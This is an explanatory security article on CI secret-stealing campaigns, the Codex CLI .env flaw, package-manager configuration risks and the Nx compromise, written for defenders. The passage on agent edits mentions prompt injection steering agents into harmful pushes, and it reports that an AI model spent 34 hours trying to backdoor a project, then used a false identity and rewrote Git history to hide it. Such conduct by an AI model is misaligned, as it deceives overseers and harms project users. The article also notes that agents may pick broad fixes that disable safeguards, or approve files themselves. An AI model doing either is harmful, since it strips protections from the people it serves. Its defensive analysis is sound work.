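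Many of these commits went directly to the default branch, the main version of the code, without a pull request. Teams often protect that branch by requiring a review or passing checks, but some of the stolen bot accounts had permission to bypass the protection. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the script could also forge passing status checks, so a green tick is weak evidence that a commit passed its checks if an attacker may have had write access.

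Once GitHub Actions ran it, the script collected the repository's secrets, cloud and SSH credentials, shell histories, and tokens for AI tools such as Cursor and Copilot. It also used the stolen credentials to get into the victims' cloud accounts, where it created new AWS access keys, changed an AWS role so that any AWS account could use it, and added credentials to Azure applications that let workflows in the compromised repository sign in. The changes to the AWS role and the Azure applications keep working after a victim replaces all the stolen secrets.

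The attacker reverted the commit and deleted the workflow run and its logs, usually within a minute. GitHub numbers runs in order, so often the only sign left in the run history was a skipped number.

Reverting the commit did not remove copies that had already left the repository. Automatic publishing had released the script in one version of a PHP package, and Zorz passes on Aikido's advice to treat any machine that installed or opened that version as compromised. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that the researchers think the package release may have been an unplanned side effect.

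#### How many repositories were affected

Aikido, the security company that named the campaign, published the main figures in *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*. According to Zorz and TechRadar, Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 repositories that received the harmless pull request. The stealer ran in at least 1,835 repositories, about 3% of that total. About one in six of the pull requests went to a repository that the account could write to but did not own, so one person's stolen token often put other people's projects at risk.

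StepSecurity's own search on November 12 found more than 63,000 of the pull requests, which fits Aikido's count. About 90% were still open, so most owners had probably not noticed them. The figure of 1,835 is a minimum. StepSecurity says the attacker pushed the stealer to thousands of repositories, and the script has settings for private repositories, which outside researchers can't see.

### GhostAction, Gheist and Testmetest

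An October report of more than 500 accounts planting malicious workflows describes a different campaign, GhostAction, which first became known in September 2025. The figure comes from Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026). The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) repeats it alongside an earlier count by another security company, GitGuardian. In the 2026 wave, the attacker added a workflow disguised as a security audit. The workflow stole the secrets that the project's workflows used and searched the entire Git history for credentials, including any committed by mistake and later deleted. The attacker used one maintainer's account to push this workflow to 318 repositories in 16 minutes.

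*Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), written for the security company Wiz, describes a separate campaign of the same name. The attacker's tool created a new branch in each repository and committed a workflow of about a dozen lines. The workflow started as soon as the tool pushed it, so nobody had to merge the branch. It printed the repository's secrets into its own log in an encoded form that GitHub's masking did not recognize. The tool then downloaded the log and deleted the run within seconds.

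*Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) treats Gheist as separate from Testmetest, another campaign that used stolen developer credentials. The counts below don't include Testmetest.

| Campaign | Source of the count | Period in 2026 | What the source counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction | GitGuardian | August 31 to September 30 | 772 public repositories belonging to 373 users and organizations |
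| GhostAction | Socket | October 7 to 9 | More than 500 accounts that added the workflow to tens of thousands of repositories |
| Gheist | McCarthy and Ramati | September 15 to October 24 | More than 850 accounts and 13,500 planted branches |
| wfx-loot | Aikido | November 10 to 12 | 4,837 accounts, 61,764 repositories that received a pull request, at least 1,835 that ran the stealer |

Only the last row includes a count of repositories in which malicious code ran. A planted workflow or branch shows that the attacker could write to the repository, but not that the attacker stole any secrets from it.

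Adding the rows together would also count some victims twice. Zorz reports that accounts hit by GhostAction in October were significantly more likely to be hit by wfx-loot. Aikido thinks different people were probably responsible for the two attacks. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker put the stealer into the malicious workflow file that GhostAction had left behind, which the owners had apparently not removed.

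### What carries over to an agent's edit

These counts show what a harmful CI edit can reach when an agent pushes with its user's token, but they don't measure how often coding agents make such edits. An agent could expose secrets by mistake, for instance by adding a debugging line, and as with Gheist, a push to an unreviewed branch can be enough. An attacker could also use prompt injection to get an agent to make a harmful edit, without stealing a token, because the agent would push the change with its own access.

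An agent could honestly give a routine change a title like those of the wfx-loot commits, such as "ci: refresh build cache", so the title is no reason for reviewers to skip the diff. Length is not a reliable sign either, because anyone who opened the diff would notice 1,500 new lines in a workflow but could miss the dozen or so that Gheist needed.

Unlike these attackers, agents usually submit their changes in pull requests, because most teams ask them to. A team loses this chance to review changes if it lets the agent's account bypass branch protection, perhaps to save time on version updates. The account then has the same weakness as the bot accounts stolen in wfx-loot.

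An agent also normally, but not always, leaves its commits, runs and logs in place, which gives an investigator much more evidence. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model spent 34 hours trying to add a backdoor to a project, then used a false identity and rewrote the Git history when someone challenged it. Teams can make such concealment harder by limiting the permissions on the agent's token. StepSecurity notes that the Fly.io app could write to repository contents, Actions and pull requests, which was enough for every step of the attack. A coding agent rarely needs write access to Actions, and without it the agent's token can't delete a workflow run.

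### Which defences would have stopped which step

| Step | Defence | Effect on these campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Using a stolen token | Short-lived tokens and quick revocation | Either would have given the attacker less time, but neither prevents the first use |
| Pushing to the default branch | Branch protection | It blocks a direct push unless the account can bypass it, and often does not cover temporary branches |
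| Starting the workflow | Rules on who may run workflows, or GitHub's hold on suspicious runs | The rules stop accounts that are not on the list, and the hold stopped Gheist in public repositories |
| Reading secrets | Required approval for a deployment environment's secrets | A job can't read those secrets until a reviewer approves it, but other repository secrets remain available |
| Sending secrets out | Blocking the attacker's known addresses | This stopped working against new copies of wfx-loot on November 12 and could not have stopped Gheist |

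Of these defences, GitHub's hold has the strongest evidence. In *GitHub Actions holds potentially malicious workflows for approval*, GitHub (2026) announced in July that it would hold suspicious runs in public repositories until someone with write access approved them in a logged-in web session, which a thief with only a token can't do. Every public Gheist run that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still waiting for approval. The hold does not apply to private repositories, where they found the workflows had run. In some organizations, someone used the organization's cloud credentials hours later to list the contents of its AWS secret store. Zorz (2026), in *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign*, points out that Wiz does not say how that person got the credentials.

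The hold did not stop wfx-loot, even though the affected repositories that researchers could see were apparently public. GitHub holds only the runs it identifies as potentially malicious. Runs from wfx-loot may have been harder to recognize because it often changed workflows and scripts that a project already used, while Gheist added nearly the same new file everywhere.

Blocking addresses failed against both wfx-loot and Gheist. The first copies of wfx-loot sent their data to a few fixed servers, but from about 05:30 UTC on November 12, new copies sent it to a chat on the messaging service Telegram. Gheist never needed an outside server, because the secrets left through GitHub's own logs. GitHub is testing a network firewall for Actions, but so far it only records outgoing traffic. A version that allowed only approved destinations could have stopped wfx-loot from sending data to Telegram,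 unless the workflow needed Telegram for its own work. It would not have stopped Gheist, because workflows must be able to reach GitHub.

After an attack, logs kept outside GitHub may be the most useful. If a project's workflows sign in to a cloud service, the cloud provider's audit log can record which branch each sign-in came from. In Gheist's case, a sign-in from one of the planted branches proves that the workflow ran, even if the attacker has deleted the run and the branch.

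## Environment files: the project .env that OpenAI's Codex CLI trusted

The wfx-loot attacker had to add commands to a workflow or a script, but an environment file can do harm without containing a command, because programs read their settings from it. In August 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point told OpenAI that a value in a project's `.env` file could make Codex CLI, the terminal version of its coding agent, start any program the repository named.

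### What .env and .envrc do

A `.env` file is a list of names and values. One for a web shop might look like this:

```
DATABASE_URL=postgres://localhost/shop_test
PAYMENT_API=https://sandbox.payments.example
```

When the shop's program starts, it loads the file and uses these addresses to reach its database and payment service. The file has no effect until a program loads it, and each program uses only the names it recognizes.

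An `.envrc` file is a script for the Bash shell, so it can contain any command:

```
dotenv
PATH_add bin
```

The tool direnv runs this script when a developer enters the folder. The first line loads the `.env` file in the same folder. The second puts the project's `bin` folder at the front of `PATH`, the list of folders that the shell searches for programs. direnv then passes the resulting values to the terminal, and every program the developer starts there inherits them. A value meant for the shop's program therefore also reaches Git, npm and any coding agent started there.

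According to direnv's change log (2025), in December 2021 version 2.30.0 began loading `.env` files in folders that had no `.envrc`, and in March 2022 version 2.31.0 turned this off by default. Users can still turn it on.

### Reading a file and changing it

An agent that reads `.env` may expose the passwords in it, for instance by copying one into code that it then commits. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, 2026) cites GitGuardian's count of 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. About 3.2% of AI-assisted commits leaked a secret, roughly double the baseline rate. The assistants may not have caused the difference, since people may use them more for new projects or for code that needs many keys. Vaughan also warns that keeping `.env` out of Git is not enough, because Codex can save the same secrets in plain text in its own folder.

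Tools can reduce this risk by withholding secrets. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a filter that removes variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names before Codex runs a command. The filter checks only variable names, so it would probably miss a password inside the address stored as `DATABASE_URL`.

Changing the file can do damage even if it holds no secrets. Suppose the shop's tests empty the database before each run, and an agent tries to fix a connection error by replacing the test database's address with the live one. The next time someone runs the same test command, it deletes the shop's orders.

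### How one value gave a repository control of Codex

Codex normally keeps its settings in a `.codex` folder in the user's home directory, but the `CODEX_HOME` environment variable can change the location. For convenience, Codex also used to load the `.env` file of whatever project it started in, and early instructions from OpenAI suggested storing the user's API key in that file.

Mill and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-61260*, showed that a repository could combine the two features. Its `.env` file set `CODEX_HOME` to a folder inside the repository, and a settings file in that folder listed an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect tools to an agent, and an MCP server is often a small program that the agent starts on the user's machine. When a developer ran `codex` in the repository, Codex read the repository's settings and immediately started the program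 listed there, with the developer's privileges and without asking. Mill and Vanunu demonstrated this by creating a file, opening the calculator and giving an outsider a remote command line. They do not report any attacks on real users.

Codex also did not ask for approval when an MCP entry's command changed, so someone could get a harmless entry through review and later replace it with a harmful one. Mill and Vanunu point out that the flaw could affect CI too if a workflow ran Codex on the project's code.

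Mill and Vanunu describe an attacker who gets both files into a repository. OpenAI's fix addressed a second possibility, that the agent itself might write them. *Commit graph* (2025), a copy of part of Codex's change history, includes Michael Bolin's August 14, 2025 change that stops `.env` files from setting any variable whose name starts with `CODEX_`. Bolin's stated reason is that Codex could otherwise create a `.env` file that points `CODEX_HOME` to a folder it controls. A sandbox that confines the agent to the project folder usually still lets it write files there. If the agent had written both files, Codex would have run the agent's chosen command with the user's full access the next time the user started it.

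A malicious repository has to include its `.env` file, so a reviewer is more likely to catch that file than an agent's edit to a `.env` file that Git ignores.

### Values that name a folder or a server

In Mill and Vanunu's example, `CODEX_HOME` pointed to a folder whose settings contained the command. OpenAI's *Environment variables* explains that this variable determines where Codex keeps its settings, login details, logs, session records and skills (reusable instructions for the agent). A developer who logged in while the variable pointed into a repository might therefore have saved their login details there too.

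Other variables work in a similar way:

| Variable | What a program uses it for | What a changed value can do |
|---|---|---|
| `CODEX_HOME` | Finding Codex's settings and login | Replace the user's settings with someone else's |
| `OPENAI_BASE_URL` | Finding the server that runs the model | Send the user's prompts and code to another server |
| `PATH` | Finding the program that matches a command | Run a different program with the same name |
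| `SSL_CERT_FILE` | Checking that a server is genuine | Make the program accept an impostor |

All four have ordinary uses. Companies often route AI requests through their own servers, and OpenAI added support for `OPENAI_BASE_URL` in Codex for them in a code change titled *feat: honor OPENAI_BASE_URL*. A reviewer who sees an unfamiliar address has to find out who runs the server.

Changing the server address could also send the existing API key to the new server, because Codex read the address and the key from separate variables. npm, by contrast, ties each token to one registry. Bolin's rule did not cover `OPENAI_BASE_URL`, which does not start with `CODEX_`, so a project's `.env` file could probably still redirect Codex's requests after that fix.

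### What OpenAI changed

Check Point reported the flaw on August 7, 2025, and OpenAI released a fix in version 0.23.0 on August 20. Mill and Vanunu tested the fix and found that it worked. In September, OpenAI released version 0.30.0, which no longer loads project `.env` files automatically. The release notes, *github openai/codex rust-v0.30.0*, list this as a breaking change. It also closed the route through `OPENAI_BASE_URL`. *Commit graph* attributes the change to reliability, because these files often contained settings that broke Codex.

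NVD's *CVE-2025-61260 Detail*, the entry in the US government's database of security flaws, lists version 0.23.0 as vulnerable, while Check Point says that version fixed the flaw. Check Point is probably right, because Bolin's change came six days before that release and Check Point tested the result. Versions 0.30.0 and later are safe from this flaw by either account.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the record to April 14, 2026 and rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. That score seems high for an attack that works only if a developer fetches the repository and starts Codex in it. The date matters more to defenders, because a team that relied on these records for warnings could have learned of the flaw eight months after the fix.

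### How direnv ties approval to content

direnv has to deal with the same danger every time a developer enters a folder, and its answer is to run nothing until the user has approved it. When it finds a new `.envrc`, it prints an error that tells the user to run `direnv allow` to approve the file's content, as LIRIS's *FAQ & Known issues*, from a French computing laboratory, shows. According to direnv's *unclutter your .profile*, this prevents new files, such as those in a repository the user has just pulled, from loading automatically.

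After any edit, direnv blocks the file until the user approves it again. This works well for agents' edits because the person whose account will run the file must approve it just before it takes effect. If an agent changes `.envrc` on one laptop and a colleague pulls the change, the colleague has to approve it too. Codex used to handle MCP entries without this approval step.

Checking a file's content does not check the other files it loads. An `.envrc` can load a second script with `source_env`, and the direnv manual (2019) warns that the security check does not apply to that script. The manual's example loads `.envrc.private`, which holds tokens, and an edit to that file takes effect without new approval. The manual does not mention a separate approval for values that `dotenv` loads from `.env`.

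The `PATH_add bin` line in the earlier example creates a similar gap. If an agent adds a program called `git` to the project's `bin` folder, the developer's next Git command runs that program, even though `.envrc` has not changed.

direnv 2.38.0 introduced a partial remedy, the `require_allowed` command. Whoever writes an `.envrc` can use it to list other files, and direnv asks for approval again whenever one of them changes. The direnv project recommends it for files that can lead to code running, such as a list of packages with install scripts. It is easy to confuse with the older `watch_file`, which reloads the environment when a file changes without asking for approval. The package manager Homebrew listed version 2.38.2 as current in November 2026, so `.envrc` files from before this year won't contain the new command unless someone has added it.

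Content approval also depends on a person giving it. An agent with permission to run any command could run `direnv allow` itself, so teams should have their agents ask before running that command.

### Approval by folder

Approval by folder is more convenient, because one decision covers every later edit. direnv offers this as an option. In folders that the user lists in its settings, it runs any `.envrc` regardless of content, even one the user previously denied. Its documentation warns that anyone who can write to such a folder can then run code on the user's computer, and a coding agent that works in the folder has that write access.

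The convenience of folder approval still matters, because a developer who has to approve the same file ten times a day will probably stop reading it. Folder approval suits a project that only its owner can change, but it is a poor choice when an agent or other people edit the project.

Codex now uses a version of this approach. According to OpenAI, it ignores the settings in a project's `.codex` folder until the user trusts the project. Even then, it ignores any setting that would redirect credentials or change the model's provider, and prints a warning. MCP servers are not on the list of ignored settings, so a trusted project can apparently still specify programs for Codex to start. Codex often keeps `.codex` read-only for the agent, but merging a colleague's change can still alter the folder.

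Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, also asks users to trust a folder before it loads the project's settings. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* says the dialog lists the files Vibe found but does not analyze them. It advises users to review the settings again whenever they change, so users have to notice changes themselves.

### Approval by file name

Vibe recognizes environment files by name and asks for approval before it reads or edits a `.env` or `.envrc` file, even if the user has set the tool involved to run without asking. This is an exception to Vibe's default mode, which accepts file edits automatically. Vibe doesn't ask about a path that the user has put on the tool's allowlist. When Vibe runs unattended, nobody can answer, so it refuses any call that needs approval unless the user has chosen to approve every call in advance.

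Vibe prompts the user before the edit, while the user still knows what task the agent is working on. It checks only its own actions, so it gives no warning about a change in a colleague's commit. direnv would catch that change in an `.envrc`, but would not stop an agent from reading the file. A developer who uses both tools gets one prompt before the edit and another before the script runs.

Codex users can block access to these files, but they have to add the rule themselves. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading or writing any file whose name ends in `.env`. Claude Code and Visual Studio Code also let users set rules for particular files.

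A rule that blocks files whose names end in `.env` does not cover `.envrc` or `.env.local`, so a team that uses those files needs further rules. Denying access can also interfere with the agent's work, because tests that the agent runs in the sandbox cannot load the blocked file. The team may then need to put the test settings in a separate file that contains no live passwords or addresses.

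## Package manager configuration: how a small edit changes what is installed or run

JavaScript package managers such as npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun each read a few text files to determine which packages to download, where to get them and which of their commands to run. A one-line edit to any of these files can change what is installed or run for everyone who later installs the project.

### What an edit to each file can change

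An installation starts with the manifest, `package.json`, which lists the packages the project needs and the versions allowed. An entry such as `"shop-dates": "^2.1.0"` allows version 2.1.0 or any later version below 3. An agent can edit the manifest to add a package or allow a wider range of versions. It can also replace the version with the address of a Git repository or an archive on a web server, so the package no longer comes from the registry.

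The package manager next reads the lockfile, which npm calls `package-lock.json`. It records the exact version of every package from an earlier installation, including packages that other packages depend on. Most entries also have a download address and a checksum, a value computed from the package's contents. If the contents change, the checksum no longer matches. An edit to the lockfile can change the version or address and replace the checksum to match. Updating one package can change hundreds of lines in this file, so an extra change is hard to spot.

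npm reads its registry and other options from `.npmrc`. According to npm's list of settings, a project's `.npmrc` takes priority over the developer's personal one, so an agent can add a line to the project's file that turns off a protection the developer had turned on. One setting makes `npm install` ignore the lockfile. In Yarn's `.yarnrc.yml`, a single line can turn dependencies' install scripts back on. Reviewers of a pnpm project have two files to check because, according to *pnpm 11.0* by pnpm's lead maintainer, Zoltan Kochan, pnpm now takes little more than registry and login settings from `.npmrc` and reads its other options from `pnpm-workspace.yaml`.

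pnpm runs the JavaScript in `.pnpmfile.cjs` during an installation, so reviewers should read the file as code. It can change which packages another package depends on. Until this summer, a project could also influence how pnpm updated itself. According to the release notes reproduced in BTClock's *chore(deps): update pnpm to v11.18.0*, `pnpm self-update` no longer loads the project's `.pnpmfile.cjs`, and a project's `.npmrc` can no longer redirect the download of pnpm. npm has a similar file, `.npm-extension.cjs`, which it skips if the user has turned scripts off.

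An install may end by running lifecycle scripts, like the one in the compromised Nx packages of August 2025. Package managers that block dependencies' scripts still run the project's own, including any that an agent has added. According to Yarn's documentation, this is because a developer who runs an install inside a project presumably trusts that project.

### A one-line registry change

Suppose the web shop's company keeps its own copy of the public registry, and an agent adds this line to the project's `.npmrc`:

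```diff
+registry=https://packages.example.com/
```

The reviewer sees one new line and an unchanged lockfile, in which every download address still begins with `https://registry.npmjs.org/`. But npm by default replaces the public registry's address with the configured one, so the next time anyone installs the project, on a laptop or a runner, npm downloads the packages from `packages.example.com`.

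npm then compares each download with the checksum in the lockfile. If the company's server holds exact copies, everything matches. If it supplies an altered version of `shop-dates` 2.1.4, the checksum differs and the installation stops. For packages that are already in the lockfile, this is good protection against a dishonest or compromised registry.

The checksums help much less once the lockfile changes. When somebody adds a package or updates `shop-dates` to 2.2.0, the lockfile has no checksum for the new version. npm records the checksum of whatever file the new registry supplies and checks later installs against it, even if that file is malicious. The same is true if the pull request that changes the registry also contains a regenerated lockfile.

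pnpm used to have gaps even for packages it had already locked. Kochan's *pnpm 11.4* explains that an ordinary `pnpm install` logged a mismatch, fetched the package details again and overwrote the old checksum. pnpm also accepted lockfile entries with no checksum at all, so someone who could edit the lockfile and control the download could substitute a package without causing an error. Since version 11.4, both cases stop the installation. Packages from Git hosts and local files remain exempt from the rule about missing checksums, because a commit identifier or a local path already determines their contents.

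By default, npm 12 blocks packages from arbitrary web addresses but exempts the registry's own host. A new registry line therefore also changes which host is exempt.

#### Secrets in the registry setting

In pnpm, a registry line could leak secrets without replacing any software. Many teams put a placeholder in `.npmrc` instead of a token, and the package manager replaces it with a value from the environment. *Why pnpm no longer expands environment variables in a repository's .npmrc* (Kochan, 2026) describes how a malicious repository could use such a placeholder to make pnpm send a secret to the repository owner's server. pnpm sent the secret while looking up packages, before any lifecycle script could run, so blocking scripts did not prevent the leak.

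Versions 10.34.2 and 11.5.3 ignore placeholders in a repository's registry and login settings, but still fill them in when they are in the developer's personal `.npmrc`. An agent that works in the project folder can edit the repository's settings but, if its sandbox is set up well, not the personal `.npmrc`.

### Why a failed installation leads to such edits

A user may reasonably ask an agent to fix a failed install, and the fix is often a configuration change. npm comes with Node, so upgrading Node can also bring stricter installation rules. Gooding (2026) reports in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* that npm's developers hoped to add npm 12 to Node 24 and 26, which would bring the new rules to projects that stay on those versions.

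When npm 12 skips a script that nobody has approved, it prints a warning and the installation still succeeds. If the script was meant to compile part of the package, the application fails later, when it tries to load the missing part, and the cause may not be obvious from the error. Gooding lists the image library sharp and the password library bcrypt among the packages that need approval. If an agent traces the failure to the skipped script, changing the project's script approvals is the right kind of repair.

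Most of these problems have both a broad and a narrow solution:

| Problem | Broad solution | Narrower solution |
|---|---|---|
| npm skipped a script that a package needs | Let every dependency run its scripts | Approve the script for one version of that package |
| npm refuses a package from a Git repository | Set `allow-git=all` | Set `allow-git=root`, which covers only packages that the project's own `package.json` names |
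| Every suitable version is too new | Turn off the minimum age | Exempt one package, or wait |
| pnpm finds a checksum that does not match | Accept the new checksum | Find out why the contents changed |
| pnpm ignores a token placeholder in the project's `.npmrc` | Tell pnpm to trust the project's file | Move the token to the user's own settings |

Either solution makes the installation succeed, so an agent that judges its work by that result has no reason to prefer the narrower one. The error message may even suggest the broader one. For example, when a checksum does not match, pnpm's error message includes the option that accepts the new contents. Kochan limited the potential damage by making this a separate option that prints a warning, and by preventing routine commands such as `pnpm update` from accepting the new contents. An agent can still use the option, and the reviewer then sees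 only a changed checksum in the lockfile.

The last problem in the table shows how a security fix can lead to a weaker setup. Kochan acknowledges that the placeholder change broke some CI pipelines, and says teams can set an environment variable in CI to make pnpm trust the repository's own `.npmrc`. He warns that this disables the protection entirely for that copy of the project. An agent asked to repair the pipeline could add the variable to the workflow in one line.

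A user can ask the agent to report why the installation failed before it changes anything, or tell it to approve only the package that failed.

### PackageGate: gaps in four package managers

In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through the install scripts of npm packages, compromising more than 700 packages and exposing data from about 25,000 repositories. Security teams then widely advised developers to turn off install scripts and commit their lockfiles. Koi's *PackageGate* describes six flaws that undermined this advice in npm, pnpm, Bun and vlt, a newer package manager built by former npm engineers. *PackageGate* was published on January 26, 2026, according to SC Media's *Six JavaScript zero-day bugs lead to fears of supply chain attack*.

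Koi sells a product that monitors installations, so it has an interest in finding such gaps. But three of the four projects fixed the flaws it reported, and GitHub, which runs npm, later confirmed the fourth project's problem in an announcement.

| Package manager | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| npm | A dependency's own `.npmrc` could make npm run a program even with scripts turned off | Closed the report, then added an optional block in February and made it the default in July |
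| pnpm | The block on scripts did not cover the preparation of packages from Git, and packages from web addresses had no checksum | Fixed in under two weeks |
| vlt | Unpacking a package could write files outside its folder, and packages from web addresses had no checksum | Fixed in eight days |
| Bun | The list of packages allowed to run scripts checked a package's name but not its source | Fixed in version 1.3.5, within three weeks |

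The missing checksums let a server send harmless code when a developer first installed the package and different code when CI installed it later, with no change to the lockfile. Koi had already seen attackers use packages downloaded from web addresses in a campaign called PhantomRaven, which reached more than 86,000 downloads by hiding its code from security scanners.

#### The dependency's own configuration file

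Only the npm flaw involved a configuration file. A dependency's `.npmrc` could replace the Git program. Codex had a similar flaw with project `.env` files, since both tools accepted settings from a folder that someone else controlled. With npm, that folder belonged to a dependency, so a team that carefully reviewed its own `.npmrc` could still be exposed.

Koi reported the flaw on November 26, 2025, and npm closed the report nine days later, saying that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. That is partly fair, because a malicious package can usually do its harm anyway once the application loads it. But turning scripts off is meant to stop npm from running a package's commands during installation, and npm's bug bounty program listed failures of that option as a focus area. Koi also found evidence that someone had already published a demonstration of the technique.

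Three weeks after Koi's post, GitHub took a different position in *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026), acknowledging the risk and introducing the `allow-git` setting. The setting allowed all Git dependencies until npm 12 so that existing projects would keep working.

npm's documentation still warns that Git dependencies "may install configuration the project does not control". A project that sets `allow-git=all` to repair an installation therefore probably accepts the old risk again, for its own dependencies and for everything they depend on.

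### Current defaults in npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun

By late 2026, all four major package managers blocked most dependencies' install scripts by default. They differ more in how they treat new releases.

| | npm 12 | pnpm 11 and 12 | Yarn 4.14 | Bun 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies' install scripts | Off unless approved | Off unless approved | Off unless enabled | Off except for trusted packages |
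| Minimum age for new releases | None | One day, with exceptions | Optional as of May 2026 | Optional |
| Command for a strict installation from the lockfile | `npm ci` | `pnpm ci` | `yarn install --immutable` | `bun install --frozen-lockfile` |

#### Install scripts

pnpm has blocked dependencies' scripts since January 2025, according to Stéphane Robert's blog. Yarn changed its default in April 2026, and npm followed in July. Bun runs scripts only for packages on a list of trusted ones, and at the time of Koi's report it came with 366 names already on that list.

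If nobody has approved a script, npm skips it and continues the installation unless the team has turned on `strict-allow-scripts`. pnpm stops the installation, according to its *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. Stopping makes the problem visible immediately, but it also gives an agent a failed installation to fix.

npm's block also covers packages that have no lifecycle script but include a `binding.gyp` file, which makes npm compile code during installation. Gooding reports that attackers had started using this file to avoid scanners that looked only for scripts.

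How much an approval protects depends on how well the scripts were checked. npm's approval command shows which packages have scripts and what command each one runs, but not what that command does, such as reading environment values or contacting a server. Blocking scripts also doesn't stop the rest of a package's code from running. If an agent installs a compromised package and then runs the tests, the harmful code can run as soon as a test loads the package.

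#### Minimum age

A minimum age helps with that problem because it blocks very new versions. According to pnpm, the npm registry usually removes malicious versions within hours, so a one-day wait will most likely avoid them. npm has a similar setting, `min-release-age`, but it is off by default. Yarn was still reminding users in May 2026 to turn on its equivalent, and Socket describes Bun's as a setting users add to their configuration.

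pnpm's default is less strict than it first appears. If pnpm selects a version that is less than a day old, it normally adds that version to a list of exceptions in `pnpm-workspace.yaml` and continues, as pnpm's release notes explain. Teams can turn on `minimumReleaseAgeStrict` to require confirmation instead. Without it, a reviewer should look for new entries in the exceptions list, which may appear in an agent's pull request even though the agent never edited the list itself.

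The age limit also delays security fixes. When it blocks a corrected version, npm's repair command, `npm audit fix`, keeps the vulnerable one and reports an error. pnpm's equivalent exempts the corrected version from the wait, which is more convenient but relies on the fix being safe.

#### Strict installation from the lockfile

`npm install` may update the lockfile if it no longer matches `package.json`. `npm ci` stops if the two don't match and otherwise installs only what the lockfile lists, so a runner that uses it cannot pick up a new version that nobody committed. If an agent replaces `npm ci` with `npm install` in a workflow to get past a mismatch, the build may pass, but the team loses this guarantee.

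A strict installation uses whatever lockfile it is given, even one the agent has just changed. Some teams therefore block agents from changing manifests and lockfiles. If agents are allowed to change them, a reviewer can check whether each new package is relevant to the task and whether any download address points to an unfamiliar host.

#### Misspelled settings

All of these protections depend on the package manager recognizing the setting. pnpm used to ignore unknown names, so a typo in `minimumReleaseAge` silently removed the team's chosen waiting period. Kochan's *pnpm 12.0* explains that pnpm now reports unknown names in `pnpm-workspace.yaml` and suggests the likely spelling. pnpm stops with an error if the project specifies a matching pnpm version, and otherwise prints a warning. npm only warns about unknown names in `.npmrc` unless the team turns on `strict-npmrc`, and a warning is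 easy to miss in the log of a successful installation.

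## Shell startup files: the Nx package compromise of August 2025

On August 26, 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about six million npm installs a week. A lifecycle script in the packages stole credentials from developers' machines and added a command to their shell startup files, `.bashrc` and `.zshrc`. npm removed most of the packages that evening, but this did not delete the command from startup files that had already been changed.

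### Which startup files run, and when

A shell, such as Bash or Zsh, is a program that runs the commands a developer types in a terminal. Which startup files it reads depends on how it starts. A login shell starts when someone signs in to a machine. An interactive shell waits for typed commands and may also be a login shell. A scripted shell runs a file of commands and exits.

| How the shell starts | Files Bash reads | Files Zsh reads |
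|---|---|---|
| Interactive, at login | The first it finds of `.bash_profile`, `.bash_login` and `.profile` | `.zshenv`, `.zprofile`, `.zshrc`, `.zlogin` |
| Interactive, not at login | `.bashrc` | `.zshenv`, `.zshrc` |
| To run a script | The file that the variable `BASH_ENV` names, if any | `.zshenv` |

The order comes from the Bash manual, which GNU publishes, and from Zsh's *Files*. Both shells also read some system-wide files in `/etc`.

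A line in `.bashrc` runs in more shells than the table shows. `.bash_profile` typically runs `.bashrc`, so login shells run it too. Bash also reads `.bashrc` when it runs a command sent over a remote shell connection.

An agent can break a shell setup by adding a file, because Bash reads only the first login file it finds. If a developer keeps all their settings in `.profile` and an agent creates `.bash_profile` to hold one new line, Bash will read the new file and ignore `.profile` from the next login.

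Two environment variables can also change which startup files run. `BASH_ENV` names a file that Bash runs before each script, and `ZDOTDIR` changes the folder where Zsh looks for a user's startup files. A developer who finds nothing unusual in `.zshrc` should therefore check that Zsh is reading that copy.

### Why one added line lasts

A line added to `.zshrc` runs in every terminal the developer opens afterwards, whichever project they are working on. It keeps running after the agent's session ends, and deleting the project or uninstalling the package that added the line does not remove it.

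Most shell startup files are outside any repository, so changes to them don't appear in a pull request. If an install script made the change, the developer may never have seen it.

If a team keeps its startup files in a shared "dotfiles" repository (so called because the file names start with a dot), a pull request shows the new line, and a colleague can question it before it reaches everyone's machines.

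### How the attacker took the release token

*S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) gives the Nx team's account of the compromise. *MAL-2025-41436* (OSV, 2025), an entry in a public database of security problems, contains the maintainers' advisory with a detailed timeline.

The compromise began with a CI workflow that the Nx team merged on August 21 to check pull request titles. The workflow inserted each title directly into a shell command, so the runner would execute any command in a title. It used the `pull_request_target` event, which gave it the main repository's token even on outsiders' pull requests. That token had write access because the repository still used GitHub's old default. GitHub made read-only the default in February 2023, but only for new repositories.

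About six hours after the merge, someone described the flaw on X. The team removed the workflow from the default branch the next afternoon and believed this solved the problem. But GitHub ran the workflow version on whichever branch a pull request targeted, and older branches still had the faulty file. GitHub Security Lab found copies on two of them after the fix.

On August 24, the attacker opened a pull request with commands in its title. The maintainers believe it targeted one of the outdated branches. According to Strumpflohner, the commands took the faulty workflow's token, used it to create a branch in which a malicious script replaced one of the project's CI scripts, and started the publishing workflow on that branch. The faulty workflow had no secrets of its own, but the publishing workflow had the token for releasing packages to npm, which the malicious script sent to an outside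 address.

Branch protection stopped the attacker from using the stolen GitHub token to change the main branch directly, but they only needed to run the publishing workflow on another branch.

Two days later, the attacker used the npm token to publish packages outside Nx's release process. The maintainers could tell that the packages hadn't come from the project's pipeline because they lacked provenance, a signed record of where a package was built. npm doesn't require provenance for installation, so users could still install them.

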